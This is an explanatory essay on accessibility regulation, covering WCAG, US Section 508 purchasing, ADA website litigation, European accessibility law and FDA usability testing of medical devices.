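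Version 2.2 is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 40500:2025. ISO and IEC adopted version 2.0 as a standard in 2012. Adoption by ISO and IEC, as Amado-Salvatierra notes, gives governments a standard they can cite in purchasing policies.

According to AudioEye, W3C will probably not produce WCAG 2.3 and has turned to WCAG 3.0, a more thorough rewrite. Among other things, it is reconsidering pass/fail scoring, under which a page with one pale caption fails Level AA, as does a page that nobody can use with a keyboard. WebAIM's 2025 scan found five or fewer errors on 23.4 percent of home pages. Only about 5 percent had no detected errors, so a simple failure rate groups the other 18 percent or so with pages that have hundreds. Large sites that change all day may never be free of failures, however hard their owners try.

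The first public draft of WCAG 3.0, in 2021, proposed ratings from 0 to 4 for each outcome and overall grades of bronze, silver and gold. Scores would give credit for partial improvement, but testers who disagree about whether a page passes are unlikely to agree more easily about whether it deserves a 2 or a 3. A legislature that adopted the scores would also have to choose a pass mark. Later drafts moved away from the numerical scale and explored other ideas, including "assertions", in which an organisation states that it followed a certain procedure, such as testing with disabled users. Assertions would make WCAG partly a process standard, and might cover problems that are hard to test with a true-or-false statement.

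## Section 508: accessibility as a condition of US government purchasing

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires US federal agencies to make the technology they develop, buy and use accessible to disabled employees and members of the public. The duty falls on the agencies rather than their suppliers, much as the European screen directive binds employers rather than software companies. But a federal agency has a detailed standard to write into its contracts, and it often spends enough to give suppliers a reason to meet it.

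### From guidelines to binding standards

Congress added Section 508 to the Act in 1986. The original version dealt with electronic office equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The law firm Wiley explained in *Little Recognized Act May Soon Result in Accessibility Regulations for IT Equipment* (2000) that this version relied on non-binding guidelines from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing. Agencies were supposed to follow the guidelines but made little progress.

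Congress rewrote the section in August 1998. *Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, as amended* gave the Access Board 18 months to issue binding standards. The council in charge of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, then had six months to incorporate them. The amendment also let disabled people file complaints against agencies that failed to comply.

The U.S. Access Board had to consult both the technology industry and disability organisations, and it missed its deadline for the standards by about ten months. The right to complain was due to start in August 2000 whether or not the standards existed. The Board recorded general agreement among commenters that industry needed time to bring products into compliance, and Congress postponed enforcement until six months after publication. The Board's *Celebrating 25 Years of Section 508 Standards* (2026)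 gives the publication date as 21 December 2000 and the enforcement date as 21 June 2001.

The revision took much longer. According to the U.S. Access Board's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Justification & Agency Performance Plan* (2026), the Board set up an advisory committee of 41 organisations in July 2006, received its report in 2008, consulted the public in 2010 and 2011, proposed a rule in 2015 and issued the final version in January 2017. The Board accidentally left out a requirement to support text telephones, which people with hearing or speech impairments use, and had to restore it a year later.

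### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an agency wants software that lets its employees book annual leave. It first researches the market and checks whether the accessibility standards apply. The standards do not cover national security systems, equipment in spaces that only service staff visit, or technology incidental to a contractor's work. Leave-booking software is none of these, so the agency includes the relevant accessibility requirements in its solicitation, the document that invites offers.

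Suppliers usually respond with an accessibility conformance report. Most produce it by filling in the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), a form published by the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. For each requirement, the supplier enters "supports", "partially supports", "does not support" or "not applicable", and adds remarks. A supplier whose calendar shows pale grey dates on white should disclose this beside the contrast criterion. Nobody outside the company has to check the entry before the agency receives it.

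The agency then compares the products. If nothing on the market fully conforms, it must buy whatever best meets both the standards and its own needs. It may also claim an exception if compliance would impose an "undue burden" or require a "fundamental alteration" of the product. Under any of these exceptions, it must still give disabled people the information another way. For the leave software, a colleague might take bookings by telephone.

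Next, the agency should put a conformance clause in the contract, test the software on delivery and report any defects to the supplier. GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* advises agencies to reject products that fail, and to write contracts that require suppliers to fix them at their own expense. It also recommends considering a supplier's accessibility record when awarding later contracts.

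If the agency accepts the faulty calendar anyway, an employee who cannot read it can file a complaint only with that agency, which handles it under its procedures for disability discrimination. A federal appeals court held in *Orozco v. Garland* (2023) that people can also sue an agency under Section 508. The Congressional Research Service describes this right to sue as limited to people who seek a court order or declaration, so a successful employee might get a usable calendar but no damages. The supplier is not the defendant in such a case and owes only what its contract requires.

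### Where the process breaks

GSA asked 60 agencies how often they carry out each purchasing step. The table shows how many do so "almost always", meaning at least 90 percent of the time.

| Step | Agencies that do it almost always |
|---|---|
| Consider accessibility in market research | 38% |
| Include all applicable requirements in the solicitation | 48% |
| Consider accessibility when evaluating products | 42% |
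| Put compliance or performance clauses in the contract | 38% |
| Report failures to the supplier when found | 45% |
| Check that delivered products conform | 30% |

Agencies are best at asking for accessibility and worst at checking whether they received it. Half of them verify that deliveries are accessible only sometimes, rarely or never. Agencies also told GSA that suppliers' conformance reports are still inconsistent or unreliable.

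These two weaknesses reinforce each other. A supplier that admits its calendar fails may lose the sale to a competitor that enters "supports" without testing, and the agency may never check that claim. Some suppliers make honest mistakes, because even experts often disagree about whether a page meets a criterion, and a software update can make an accurate report wrong. But an agency that never tests the product cannot tell whether the supplier prepared its report carefully.

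GSA found no meaningful correlation between an agency's score for purchasing practices and the conformance of the technology it had tested. Scores for testing and repair correlated moderately and positively with conformance. Agencies supplied all these figures themselves, so the correlations are not strong evidence, but they fit the obvious explanation that a contract clause achieves little if nobody tests the product.

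Few agencies have the staff to do much testing. Of the 60, 35 have only a part-time Section 508 manager, who spends an average of about nine hours a week on the work, and eight have no manager. GSA has built a trial version of a shared repository for conformance reports, which could spare agencies from repeating one another's checks, though it will save less work if the reports are wrong.

About half of all agencies do not track exceptions. Eight agencies reported 979 current "best meets" exceptions, compared with 45 for undue burden. Roughly two-thirds of agencies do not create or maintain plans for alternative access, although the law requires them to provide such access whenever they use an exception.

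Complaints catch few of these failures. Fifteen agencies received a total of 136 complaints in a year, 81 of them at one agency. By contrast, the Access Board itself investigates accessibility complaints about federal buildings. It received 320 in the 2025 fiscal year and closed 100 cases after the responsible agency or owner had fixed the problem. It reports full compliance wherever it has required a correction. Buildings are easier to inspect than software that changes every month, but people who complain about buildings also have an outside investigator.

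A 2024 Senate bill would have given the Board a similar role under Section 508, but it did not pass. GSA has since asked Congress to explore stronger enforcement and suggested federal cybersecurity as a model. Under that model, officials must authorise a system before it goes into use, and agencies then monitor it continuously.

### The government's assessments of itself

Since 1998 the law has required the Attorney General to report on compliance every two years. The Department of Justice's *Section 508 Home Page* shows that the early reports fell behind schedule. The first appeared in April 2000, and the report from a survey announced in January 2001 did not appear until June 2004. In December 2022 Congress also required GSA to assess compliance annually. The first assessment found compliance "well below expectations" more than 20 years after the standards took effect.

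In GSA's third assessment, published in March 2026 and covering the 2025 fiscal year, agencies scored an average of 1.96 out of 5 for conformance. The U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) acknowledges that purchasing practices have improved but concludes that the government still does not meet its legal obligations.

The score combines nine equally weighted measures, most of which are the share of tested items that fully conform. An agency gets zero on a measure if it has the technology but no test results, and full marks if it does not have that kind of technology. An agency that tested none of its web pages therefore scores the same on that measure as one whose tested pages all failed. The average reflects how little agencies test as much as how accessible their technology is.

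Among the most viewed items, 37 percent of public web pages, 41 percent of intranet pages, 37 percent of public documents and 45 percent of videos fully conformed. The previous year's figures were 23 percent for public websites and 20 percent for intranet pages, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA's latest Section 508 assessment*. GSA warns against comparing the two years because fewer agencies responded in 2025, and fewer respondents reported zeros for lack of testing resources.

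The results also depend heavily on which pages agencies count. Of all the public web pages they had tested in the past year, 72 percent fully conformed, almost double the rate for the most viewed pages. Each agency could list only ten pages as its most viewed, while a few agencies with very large websites can dominate the count of all tested pages. GSA found that agencies that test a narrow selection of their technology often report higher conformance than agencies that test more broadly.

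The figures for software are the most relevant to purchasing, and they are poor. The agencies that supplied data had tested only 5 percent of their software in the past year, and 47 percent of what they tested fully conformed. So about 2 percent of their software had a recent test showing full conformance, though much of the rest may work well for disabled employees.

GSA did not independently check any of the answers, and 43 agencies failed to respond. The missing agencies could be better than average, though an agency with good results has more reason to report them. The assessment is strong evidence that agencies test too little, but much weaker evidence of the true conformance rate.

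The 2022 law also requires agencies to judge usability by consulting disabled people, but only 28 percent of agencies have a process for doing so. Between 12 and 17 percent test technology with disabled users before release, depending on the type of technology.

### The cost of naming a fixed version

The 2017 rule incorporates W3C's WCAG 2.0 by reference, making its Level A and AA success criteria binding on agencies without reprinting them. The Director of the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal regulations, must approve each document an agency incorporates this way. The U.S. Access Board keeps copies for public inspection. If an incorporated standard conflicts with the Board's own text, the Board's text prevails.

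Agencies must also explain how the public can obtain the documents they incorporate. This was easy for WCAG, which anyone can read online. The U.S. Access Board pointed out that W3C also offers free technical help on every requirement, which would make the new standards easier to learn.

The approval covers only WCAG 2.0, so federal requirements did not change when W3C published versions 2.1 and 2.2. An agency's chart can still pass with lines too pale for many people to see, and its developers must still meet a criterion on code structure that W3C has since dropped.

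With a fixed version, a supplier that starts designing a product today knows what the standard will require when the product goes on sale, and a tester can apply the same criteria to every bid. If the rule required "the latest version", W3C, some of whose members sell software to the government, could change federal purchasing requirements without any government decision. The public can also comment on a federal rule, including its cost, before it takes effect.

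However, the Access Board has updated the standards too slowly for these advantages to be worth the delay. WCAG 2.0 was already eight years old when the Board adopted it, and it is now about 18. Each change to the standards also requires a change to the purchasing regulation that contracting officers use. The law allows six months for this, but the regulation did not incorporate the 2017 standards until 2021.

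Agencies have some room to go beyond WCAG 2.0. The Congressional Research Service notes that the standards permit alternative designs that provide equal or greater accessibility, and some agencies have written their own guidance on WCAG 2.2. But a supplier that meets version 2.0 still satisfies the federal standard, and if each agency asks for a different version, suppliers lose the single target that made the fixed version attractive.

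No update to the Section 508 standards appears to be coming soon. The law tells the U.S. Access Board to review its standards "periodically", with no deadline. The Board's January 2026 budget plan lists no revision of the Section 508 standards among current or planned rules, and the one planned rule that mentions Section 508 concerns the Board's own compliance. The announcements in *Access Board News* from May to October 2026 do not mention a revision either. The Board has shelved several other accessibility rules under the current administration's deregulation policy. It concedes that Europe has "surpassed the U.S. requirements", because the European standard EN 301 549 has adopted WCAG 2.1.

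Congress could reduce the delay without giving W3C control over the rules. For example, it could require the Board to decide within a year of each new version whether to adopt it, and have the purchasing regulation refer to the version the Board has approved. Suppliers would still have a fixed version to work from, and the public could still comment.

### Did federal buying improve products for everyone?

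Supporters of purchasing rules often argue that these rules improve products well beyond government. This is plausible because once a company has made its leave calendar work from a keyboard for federal customers, selling everyone that version would cost less than maintaining a separate one without the feature. The commenters who asked for a delay in 2000 evidently expected companies to change their products.

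The U.S. Access Board's *Information and Communication Technology (ICT) Standards and Guidelines* (2015) extended the argument to international standards, predicting that the market for accessible products would grow and attract more suppliers if American and European buyers asked for the same things. This prediction was made in support of a proposed rule and was not a measurement of what companies had done since 2001.

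The purchasing records suggest that any effect has been incomplete. Agencies made the 979 "best meets" exceptions because they found no fully conforming product on the market. These figures cover only eight agencies and do not show how close the products came to conforming, so products may still have improved considerably. But federal buyers were still not getting everything they had asked for nearly 25 years after the standards became enforceable.

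Weak checking also undermines the economic argument. A company has to improve its product only if a false or careless conformance report would cost it sales. Otherwise, it can save money by completing the VPAT without fixing the calendar. GSA has recommended that Congress use agencies' test results to assess the accessibility of software from major suppliers whose products are widely used across government.

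Federal buying probably improved some products that large suppliers sell to everyone, but these records don't show how many. A better test would compare products from before and after 2001, and companies with and without federal customers. This would be harder for recent years, because the same companies now also face accessibility lawsuits and European law.

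## Accessibility duties beyond government purchasing: US lawsuits and European law

Section 508 does not cover most of the websites people use every day, such as those of shops, banks and city councils. In the United States, the owners of these sites have duties under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a 1990 civil rights law that does not mention websites. The European Union has instead adopted directives that explicitly cover websites and leave the technical detail to a harmonised standard.

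| Law | Who must comply | Technical standard | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA, Title II (1990) | US state and local governments | WCAG 2.1 Level AA, from April 2027 or April 2028 | The Justice Department and affected people |
| ADA, Title III (1990) | US businesses open to the public | None named | The Justice Department and affected people |
| Directive 2016/2102 (2016) | Public bodies in the EU | EN 301 549, which gives a presumption of conformity | National authorities |
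| European Accessibility Act (2019) | Companies that sell certain products and services in the EU | Harmonised standards, once the Commission cites them | National authorities, and consumers through national procedures |

### How a 1990 law came to cover websites

Title III of the ADA forbids discrimination in the "full and equal enjoyment" of the goods and services of any "place of public accommodation", which in practice means a business open to the public. The Justice Department advised in 1996 that such businesses had to make their websites accessible, according to *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA* (Sommerfield, Hill and colleagues). That advice was not a regulation, so judges had to decide whether a law about places applied to websites.

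An early test came in 2006, when the National Federation of the Blind (NFB) sued Target, a chain with about 1,400 stores, because its website lacked the text alternatives that screen readers need. Customers could buy goods on the site, refill prescriptions, order photo prints for collection and print coupons to use in a store. Target argued that the ADA covered only physical spaces. In *National Federation of the Blind et al v. Target Corporation* (2006), the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that a place of public accommodation had to be physical, because an appeals court had already ruled that way. But the ADA protects the services *of* such a place, not just services *in* it, and the court saw the website as a gateway to the stores.

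Under this reasoning, a blind customer could sue because she couldn't refill a prescription for collection at a store, but not because she couldn't buy a lamp that Target sold only online. The judge dismissed the part of the NFB's claim unconnected to the stores, the German trade magazine Computerwoche reported.

The court ruled early in the case, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so it never found that Target had broken the law. Target later settled for $6 million without admitting that its site was inaccessible. Blind Californians who had encountered barriers could claim up to $7,000 each, according to Out-Law News' *Target's $6m web accessibility payout is a warning to all US sites*. Title III lets private plaintiffs win only court orders and legal fees, but some state laws, including California's, also allow damages.

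Domino's raised a different objection when Guillermo Robles, a blind customer, sued because he could not fully use its website and app to order pizza. The company argued that it could not fairly be liable when the government had never explained what an accessible website was. A trial court agreed and dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *Robles v. Domino's Pizza, LLC* (2019). It held that the ADA applied because the website and app were two of the main ways to order from Domino's restaurants. It also held that the company had fair notice of its duty to serve disabled customers, even without detailed rules. According to the opinion, as quoted in Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Has No Due Process Concerns About ADA Compliance*, the Constitution does not require the government to "spell out exactly how Domino's should fulfill this obligation".

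Under the Ninth Circuit's ruling, a court could order Domino's to conform to WCAG as a remedy after finding that it had violated the ADA, but failing a WCAG success criterion was not in itself a violation. The judges expressed no opinion on whether the site or app complied, as Akin Gump's *Ninth Circuit Determines that Absence of Federal Guidance Is No Bar* notes, and sent the case back to the trial court. The duty they upheld is about as vague as the European screen directive's duty to consider whether software is "easy to use", but any blind customer can sue over the American duty.

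The third case had the opposite result, at least for a time. Juan Carlos Gil, a blind customer of the Winn-Dixie supermarket chain, could not use its website with his screen reader. In 2017 a Florida trial court ordered the company to make the site conform to WCAG 2.0, including the parts that other companies supplied. The court also required Winn-Dixie to publish an accessibility policy and train its staff, according to the Southeast ADA Center.

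In *Gil v. Winn-Dixie* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit overturned that judgment. It held that only physical places count as places of public accommodation, and that the website did not keep Gil from using the stores. The site sold nothing, and Gil could still shop and collect prescriptions in person. Judge Pryor dissented, writing that the decision let stores offer blind customers "an inferior version" of their services, Courthouse News reported.

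Both retailers' websites offered prescription refills and coupons. The California court had treated these as services of the stores, while the Eleventh Circuit thought it was enough that Gil could get what he needed by going to a store. The Eleventh Circuit's opinion is no longer binding, because the court withdrew it in December 2021, less than nine months after issuing it, on the grounds that the order against Winn-Dixie had expired in 2020 and left no live dispute to decide.

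Federal appeals courts still disagree about whether the ADA covers websites that have no connection with physical premises. According to Perkins Coie, a law firm, courts in the Third, Sixth and Ninth Circuits require such a connection. Courts in the First and Seventh Circuits have not, so the law can cover an online-only business there. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. Nakata (2026), in *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, found that the outcome of a case still depended on where the plaintiff filed it.

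### The federal rule and its delay

The Justice Department could have removed much of this uncertainty with a regulation, and in 2010 it began work on one for both governments and businesses. The department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) recounts what followed. About 400 people and groups commented, but they did not agree on how long organisations should have to comply. In 2015 the department split the work into separate rules for governments and businesses, and in 2016 it asked for more comments on the government rule. This time, commenters suggested deadlines ranging from immediately to ten years. In December 2017 the department abandoned both rules, saying it was considering whether specific web standards were "necessary and appropriate".

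The US Department of Justice revived only the rulemaking for state and local governments. Its April 2024 rule requires them to make their web content and mobile apps conform to WCAG 2.1 at Level AA, including content that contractors provide for them. Governments with populations of 50,000 or more had until 24 April 2026, and smaller governments and special districts had another year. The rule incorporates the June 2018 text of WCAG 2.1 by reference, although W3C had already published version 2.2.

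On 20 April 2026, four days before the first deadline, the department postponed the two deadlines to 26 April 2027 and 26 April 2028. The Department of Health and Human Services similarly postponed the first deadline for organisations with 15 or more employees that receive its funding to May 2027, according to Jenkins and Vu (2026).

The Justice Department's main reason was that it had overestimated governments' resources and what the available technology could do. Universities and school districts had told it that they lacked money and staff, and it concluded that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. Most of the evidence it described was correspondence, including one association's survey of 60 members. Amado-Salvatierra's small trial found that AI can follow WCAG when it writes new teaching materials. Old scanned documents and mathematical notation are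 harder to make accessible.

Accessibility organisations replied that many colleges had already made progress, and that even complex learning software can be accessible if developers plan for it from the start. The NFB pointed out that the rule had been under consideration for 14 years. Governments could already claim an exception for changes that would impose an undue burden. The department answered that using the exception takes time and written analysis, and does not prevent a lawsuit. Because private parties can sue under Title II, the department could not protect governments from lawsuits by declining to enforce the deadline.

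The department also objected that WCAG's 2018 text, though fixed, links to explanatory pages that W3C can revise at any time. It argued that these pages alter the requirements. This is mostly wrong, since W3C states that its techniques are optional, but the argument has some merit in borderline cases, such as whether to round contrast ratios, which W3C's guidance advises against. The department could have handled these cases by publishing its own dated test procedure, as the Access Board has done for federal agencies, without delaying the whole rule.

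The department put the savings from the delay at about $2.8 billion over ten years, after discounting future costs. About $1.0 billion comes from paying the start-up costs a year later, and the rest from one fewer year of running costs. It did not estimate what disabled people would lose in that year. Its 2024 analysis, using the longer deadlines, had put the rule's average annual benefits at about $4.5 billion and its costs at $3.2 billion. The loss from the delay may be much smaller than the benefit estimate suggests if few governments would have met the original deadline, but the department had no figure for how many would have.

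The NFB sued in Maryland on 27 May 2026. It argues that the two departments had no good cause to skip public comment before changing the dates, and that the Justice Department did not seriously consider the effects on disabled people. In November, *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (Sims, 2026) still treated the extended deadline as the one to prepare for and called the timeline tight. The rule may change again before that deadline, because the Justice Department plans further rulemaking on its substance. Until then, the ADA's general terms still require governments to make their online services accessible.

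### Lawsuits without a named standard

Only those general terms apply to businesses. WCAG has become binding on businesses mainly through individual cases, such as the Justice Department's 2014 settlement with the online grocer Peapod, which specified version 2.0, and its 2022 settlement with the pharmacy chain CVS, which specified version 2.1. Sommerfield and colleagues report that most companies aim for Level AA of the current version, which is a sensible guess about what a court would accept.

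Launey and Vu (2026) counted 3,117 federal lawsuits over website accessibility in 2025, 27 percent more than in 2024. These made up 36 percent of all federal lawsuits under Title III. Launey and Vu are lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, a firm that defends businesses in such cases.

| Year | All federal website suits | New York | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 814 | 335 | 325 | 9 |
| 2018 | 2,258 | 1,564 | 576 | 10 |
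| 2019 | 2,256 | 1,358 | 529 | 121 |
| 2020 | 2,523 | 1,694 | 302 | 223 |
| 2021 | 2,895 | 2,074 | 185 | 360 |
| 2022 | 3,255 | 2,560 | 310 | 126 |
| 2023 | 2,794 | 2,152 | 385 | 30 |
| 2024 | 2,452 | 1,564 | 470 | 3 |
| 2025 | 3,117 | 1,021 | 961 | 4 |

The state figures reflect court decisions more than the quality of websites. Federal suits nearly vanished in California after appeals courts there decided that the ADA does not cover businesses that operate only online. Most federal judges in New York who have considered the question disagree, but they have recently demanded more proof that a plaintiff really wanted to use the site. Many plaintiffs have responded by suing in state courts, whose cases these figures leave out.

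UsableNet's *2025 Year–End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* (2025) lists 3,195 federal suits by mid-December, close to Seyfarth's total, and another 1,919 in the state courts of New York and California. But UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, reported a slight fall in federal suits from 2024, while Seyfarth reported a 27 percent rise. Their counts must therefore differ mainly for 2024, which makes the rise less certain than the 2025 total. For the first half of 2026, Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) counted 5,006 federal Title III suits of every kind, up 9 percent on a year earlier, but did not separate the website cases.

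A few law firms file many of these suits. Barclay Damon, a law firm that has warned businesses about such suits, attributes more than 3,000 federal website suits to one plaintiffs' firm, more than 2,700 to another and more than 2,600 to a third. Together these equal more than a third of the federal suits Seyfarth counted from 2017 to 2025, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same period.

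Businesses complain that such suits produce settlements but few repairs, and the incentives make this plausible. Defending a case usually costs far more than settling it, so very few go to trial. A typical settlement includes a promise to fix the site and a payment for the plaintiff's lawyers, sometimes with damages. The lawyers are paid whether or not anyone later checks the site. Without a named standard, a company also can't easily prove that its site was already accessible enough.

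UsableNet found that 45 percent of the federal suits in 2025 targeted companies that plaintiffs had sued before. This fits the complaint but does not prove it. A company may own several websites, or a redesign may have broken a site it had already repaired. UsableNet also has an interest in persuading companies that a partial repair will not protect them. Neither its count nor Seyfarth's shows whether defendants fixed their sites. A better test would be to scan the sites of sued companies before and after settlement, and compare them with the sites of similar companies that had not been sued.

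Defenders of private suits reply that nobody else was enforcing the law, which slightly overstates the case, since the Justice Department reached settlements with companies such as Peapod and CVS. But Sommerfield and colleagues say the department enforced the law mostly under Democratic administrations, and they expect little enforcement under the present one. For most businesses, a private lawsuit is the only enforcement they are likely to face. Stopping serial suits without replacing them would leave blind customers with a right that few could afford to use.

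Several bills in Congress would have made plaintiffs notify a business and give it time to fix its site before suing, but none has reached a floor vote. This requirement would spare a small shop a lawsuit over a fault it did not know about, but it would also let any business do nothing, without legal risk, until it received a notice. A bipartisan 2025 bill, H.R. 3417, would instead keep the right to sue and apply Title III to businesses that operate only online. It would have federal agencies issue technical standards within two years and update them every three years. Companies would then have specific standards to meet, and the regular updates would avoid the long delays that have left Section 508 on WCAG 2.0.

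Some businesses have tried to protect themselves from lawsuits more cheaply by installing "widgets", add-ons sold as automatic repairs for inaccessible websites. Widgets leave the faults in the underlying code and can interfere with screen readers. They also do not reliably prevent lawsuits: UsableNet's monthly figures for 2025 add up to 1,416 suits against companies that used one. These figures do not show whether widgets make a lawsuit more likely, because UsableNet does not say how many companies used them without being sued.

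In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, took action against the widget seller accessiBe, alleging that it had falsely claimed its product could make any website conform to WCAG and had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC's order, made final that April, forbids the conformance claim unless accessiBe has evidence to support it. The FTC could bring this case because conformance is testable. The claim is false if a website's menus and images still fail, whereas a promise to make the site "friendlier" would be hard to disprove.

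### Europe's standard, from purchasing to law

The European approach also began with government purchasing. In December 2005 the European Commission issued mandate 376, which asked the three European standards organisations to write accessibility requirements that public buyers could use for information technology. The organisations published the resulting standard, EN 301 549, in 2014. It covers hardware, software, documents and websites, and adopts WCAG's Level A and AA criteria for web pages. At first, suppliers had to meet the standard only if a public buyer included it in a contract.

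Directive 2016/2102 then required public bodies to make their websites and mobile apps "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust", whether or not they were purchasing anything. W3C groups the WCAG criteria under these four principles. New websites had to comply from September 2019, older ones from September 2020 and apps from June 2021. A public body can claim an exception if compliance would impose a disproportionate burden.

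Nobody could test whether a page is "perceivable" without more detail, which the directive leaves to harmonised standards. In December 2018 the Commission cited a new version of EN 301 549 in the Official Journal, which gave it legal effect under the directive. That version already included WCAG 2.1, which W3C had published in June. In 2021 the Commission replaced the citation with one for a later version, which did not require changing the directive's wording.

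Suppose a city library's website shows its opening hours in grey (#767676) on a white background. The directive requires only that the text be perceivable. An annex to EN 301 549 links that duty to clauses of the standard, including clause 9.1.4.3, which repeats WCAG's contrast criterion. This grey just meets that criterion. If the site also meets all the other relevant clauses, it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the national authority treats it as satisfying the directive.

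The library may choose a different solution, such as letting each reader pick the colours, but it must then show by other means that the result meets the directive. Claiming to follow the standard does not protect the library if its pages fail to do so. If an inspector finds that the opening hours are actually in the slightly paler #777777, the text fails the clause and the presumption does not apply.

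This gives public bodies a test they can apply before anyone complains, which American businesses lack. The duty also isn't tied to one version of the standard, so the Commission can move to a newer version without new legislation. But the standards organisations must first write that version, and the Commission must cite it. In mid-2025, nearly two years after W3C published WCAG 2.2, the standards organisations were still preparing the revision of EN 301 549 that would add it.

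### Monitoring and the first European cases

Public bodies must publish an accessibility statement for each site and give users a way to report problems. Each member state must also test a sample of sites and publish the results every three years. It checks many sites quickly, largely with software, and a smaller number in depth. These results are better evidence than the US government's assessments under Section 508, in which agencies report on themselves.

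The first national reports, covering 2020 and 2021, generally found that few of the sites examined in depth met every requirement, even though the deadline for older sites had passed in September 2020. As with WebAIM's scans, a pass rate does not show how serious the failures were. The countries also chose their samples and reported their results differently, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking them.

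The European Accessibility Act extended similar duties to private companies from 28 June 2025. It is a directive, so each member state puts it into national law and sets its own penalties. It covers online shops, consumer banking, e-books, computers, smartphones and ticket machines, among other things. Very small companies that provide services are exempt. Puri and Dixon (2026), in *Designing AI for Real Users*, note that the duties apply to digital services in general, not to AI in particular. A shop's AI assistant therefore comes under the same law as its checkout page, though guidance on adaptive and generative systems is still developing.

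The Act provides for a presumption of conformity, but when it began to apply, the Commission had cited EN 301 549 only under the directive on public bodies. A retailer could use the standard as a sensible benchmark, much as an American company uses WCAG, but meeting it did not yet bring the legal presumption.

One of the first cases came from France. In July 2025 two disability associations, ApiDV and Droit Pluriel, gave formal notice to the retailers Auchan, Carrefour, E.Leclerc and Picard that blind people could not use their online grocery services. In November the associations went to court to seek urgent orders. The Act relies mainly on national authorities for enforcement, but it also lets consumers and associations take legal action, and in this case the associations acted before the authorities did.

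## Required user testing for medical products, voluntary limits for car screens

Accessibility laws mostly deal with faulty websites after publication, but regulators check many medical devices before sale. If misuse of a device could seriously hurt someone, the manufacturer's evidence often includes tests with users. US guidance on car screens also relies on user tests. Its limits are more exact than anything in the medical guidance, but they are voluntary.

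### Testing a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains how manufacturers should study the way people use their products. Manufacturers may follow it or take another approach that satisfies the law. But many devices need FDA's permission before they go on sale, and US quality regulations separately require the makers of certain devices to validate their designs. A company that ignores the guidance still has to persuade FDA that people can use its device safely.

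IEC 62366-1 is the international process standard for usability engineering of medical devices. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists it among the standards that FDA recognises. In August 2026 FDA revised its guidance and brought its definitions closer to the standard's, according to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy. The recommended process stayed largely the same.

For example, the manufacturer of an infusion pump, which delivers fluids or drugs into a patient's body, first describes who will use it, where, and with how much training. The users might be nurses on a noisy ward or patients at home. The manufacturer then lists the users' tasks and identifies the critical ones. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm, including harm from compromised medical care. To find these tasks, the manufacturer can study complaints about earlier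 models, break each procedure into steps, ask experts, and watch people at work.

The FDA tells manufacturers to judge errors by how severe the harm could be, not by how likely the error is, which is very hard to estimate. Many errors are discovered only when somebody watches people use the device.

While the design is still changing, the company runs informal tests. Participants might think aloud as they work, or operate a prototype attached to a manikin. When a test reveals a hazard, the best response is to change the design to remove it. The next best is to add a safeguard such as an alarm. Warnings and extra training come last, because people forget training and may not have the manual with them. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a user setting up a dialysis machine swaps the containers of fresh and used fluid, because both fit either port. Different connectors would make this mistake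 impossible, while new labels would only make it less likely.

The company then runs a validation test on the final design. FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and it treats professionals and lay people, or adults and children, as separate groups. A pump for nurses, adult patients and children would therefore need at least 45 participants. Participants perform every critical task under realistic conditions, with dim light or competing alarms if real users would face them. The company's own employees should not take part, except in rare cases. Participants should not think aloud, because people don't do that when they use the device at work or at home. If real users would receive training, participants should get similar training and then a break of an hour to several days, so they have time to forget some of it.

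### Why 15 people?

The figure comes largely from a 2003 study in which Faulkner collected data from 60 people with varying computer experience as they used one piece of software. Faulkner then compared how many of the known problems would have turned up in samples of different sizes. FDA reprints the results, which are rounded in the table below.

| People in the sample | Problems found on average | Problems found by the worst sample |
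|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Increasing the number of participants from five to 15 makes a test much less likely to miss many of the problems, and going from 15 to 30 adds little. But these results are averages over all the problems in one program, and a rare error is much easier to miss. Suppose one user in 20 would make a particular mistake. If participants act independently, the chance that all 15 avoid it is 0.95^15, or about 46 percent. With 30 participants it is still about 21 percent, so a test in which nobody makes a dangerous error is weak evidence that the error is rare.

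The FDA acknowledges that the assumptions behind such calculations do not hold in the real world, and calls 15 participants a practical minimum. It also says that the test is mainly meant to find which part of the interface causes errors, not to measure how often they happen.

### What happens to the errors

After the test, the company interviews the participants about every error and every "close call", a potentially harmful mistake that someone corrected in time. People often cannot explain their errors, and some never notice them. In a hypothetical case from the FDA guidance, three participants start to purge an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. In the interviews, they say the purge options on the screen confused them, and two people who made no error mention the same confusion. The company redesigns the screen and tests again, and nobody repeats the mistake.

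Redesigning an interface cannot prevent every error. In another of the examples, several people testing a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and understand the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it". FDA would accept this risk because further changes to the interface would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the danger.

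FDA does not accept a plan to fix a harmful design flaw in the next version. Nor does it accept a claim that better instructions or more training will solve the problem, unless the company has data showing that they do. The records must include what happened when people used the finished design, which partly addresses the usual objection to process standards, that a company can complete every step and still sell a poor product.

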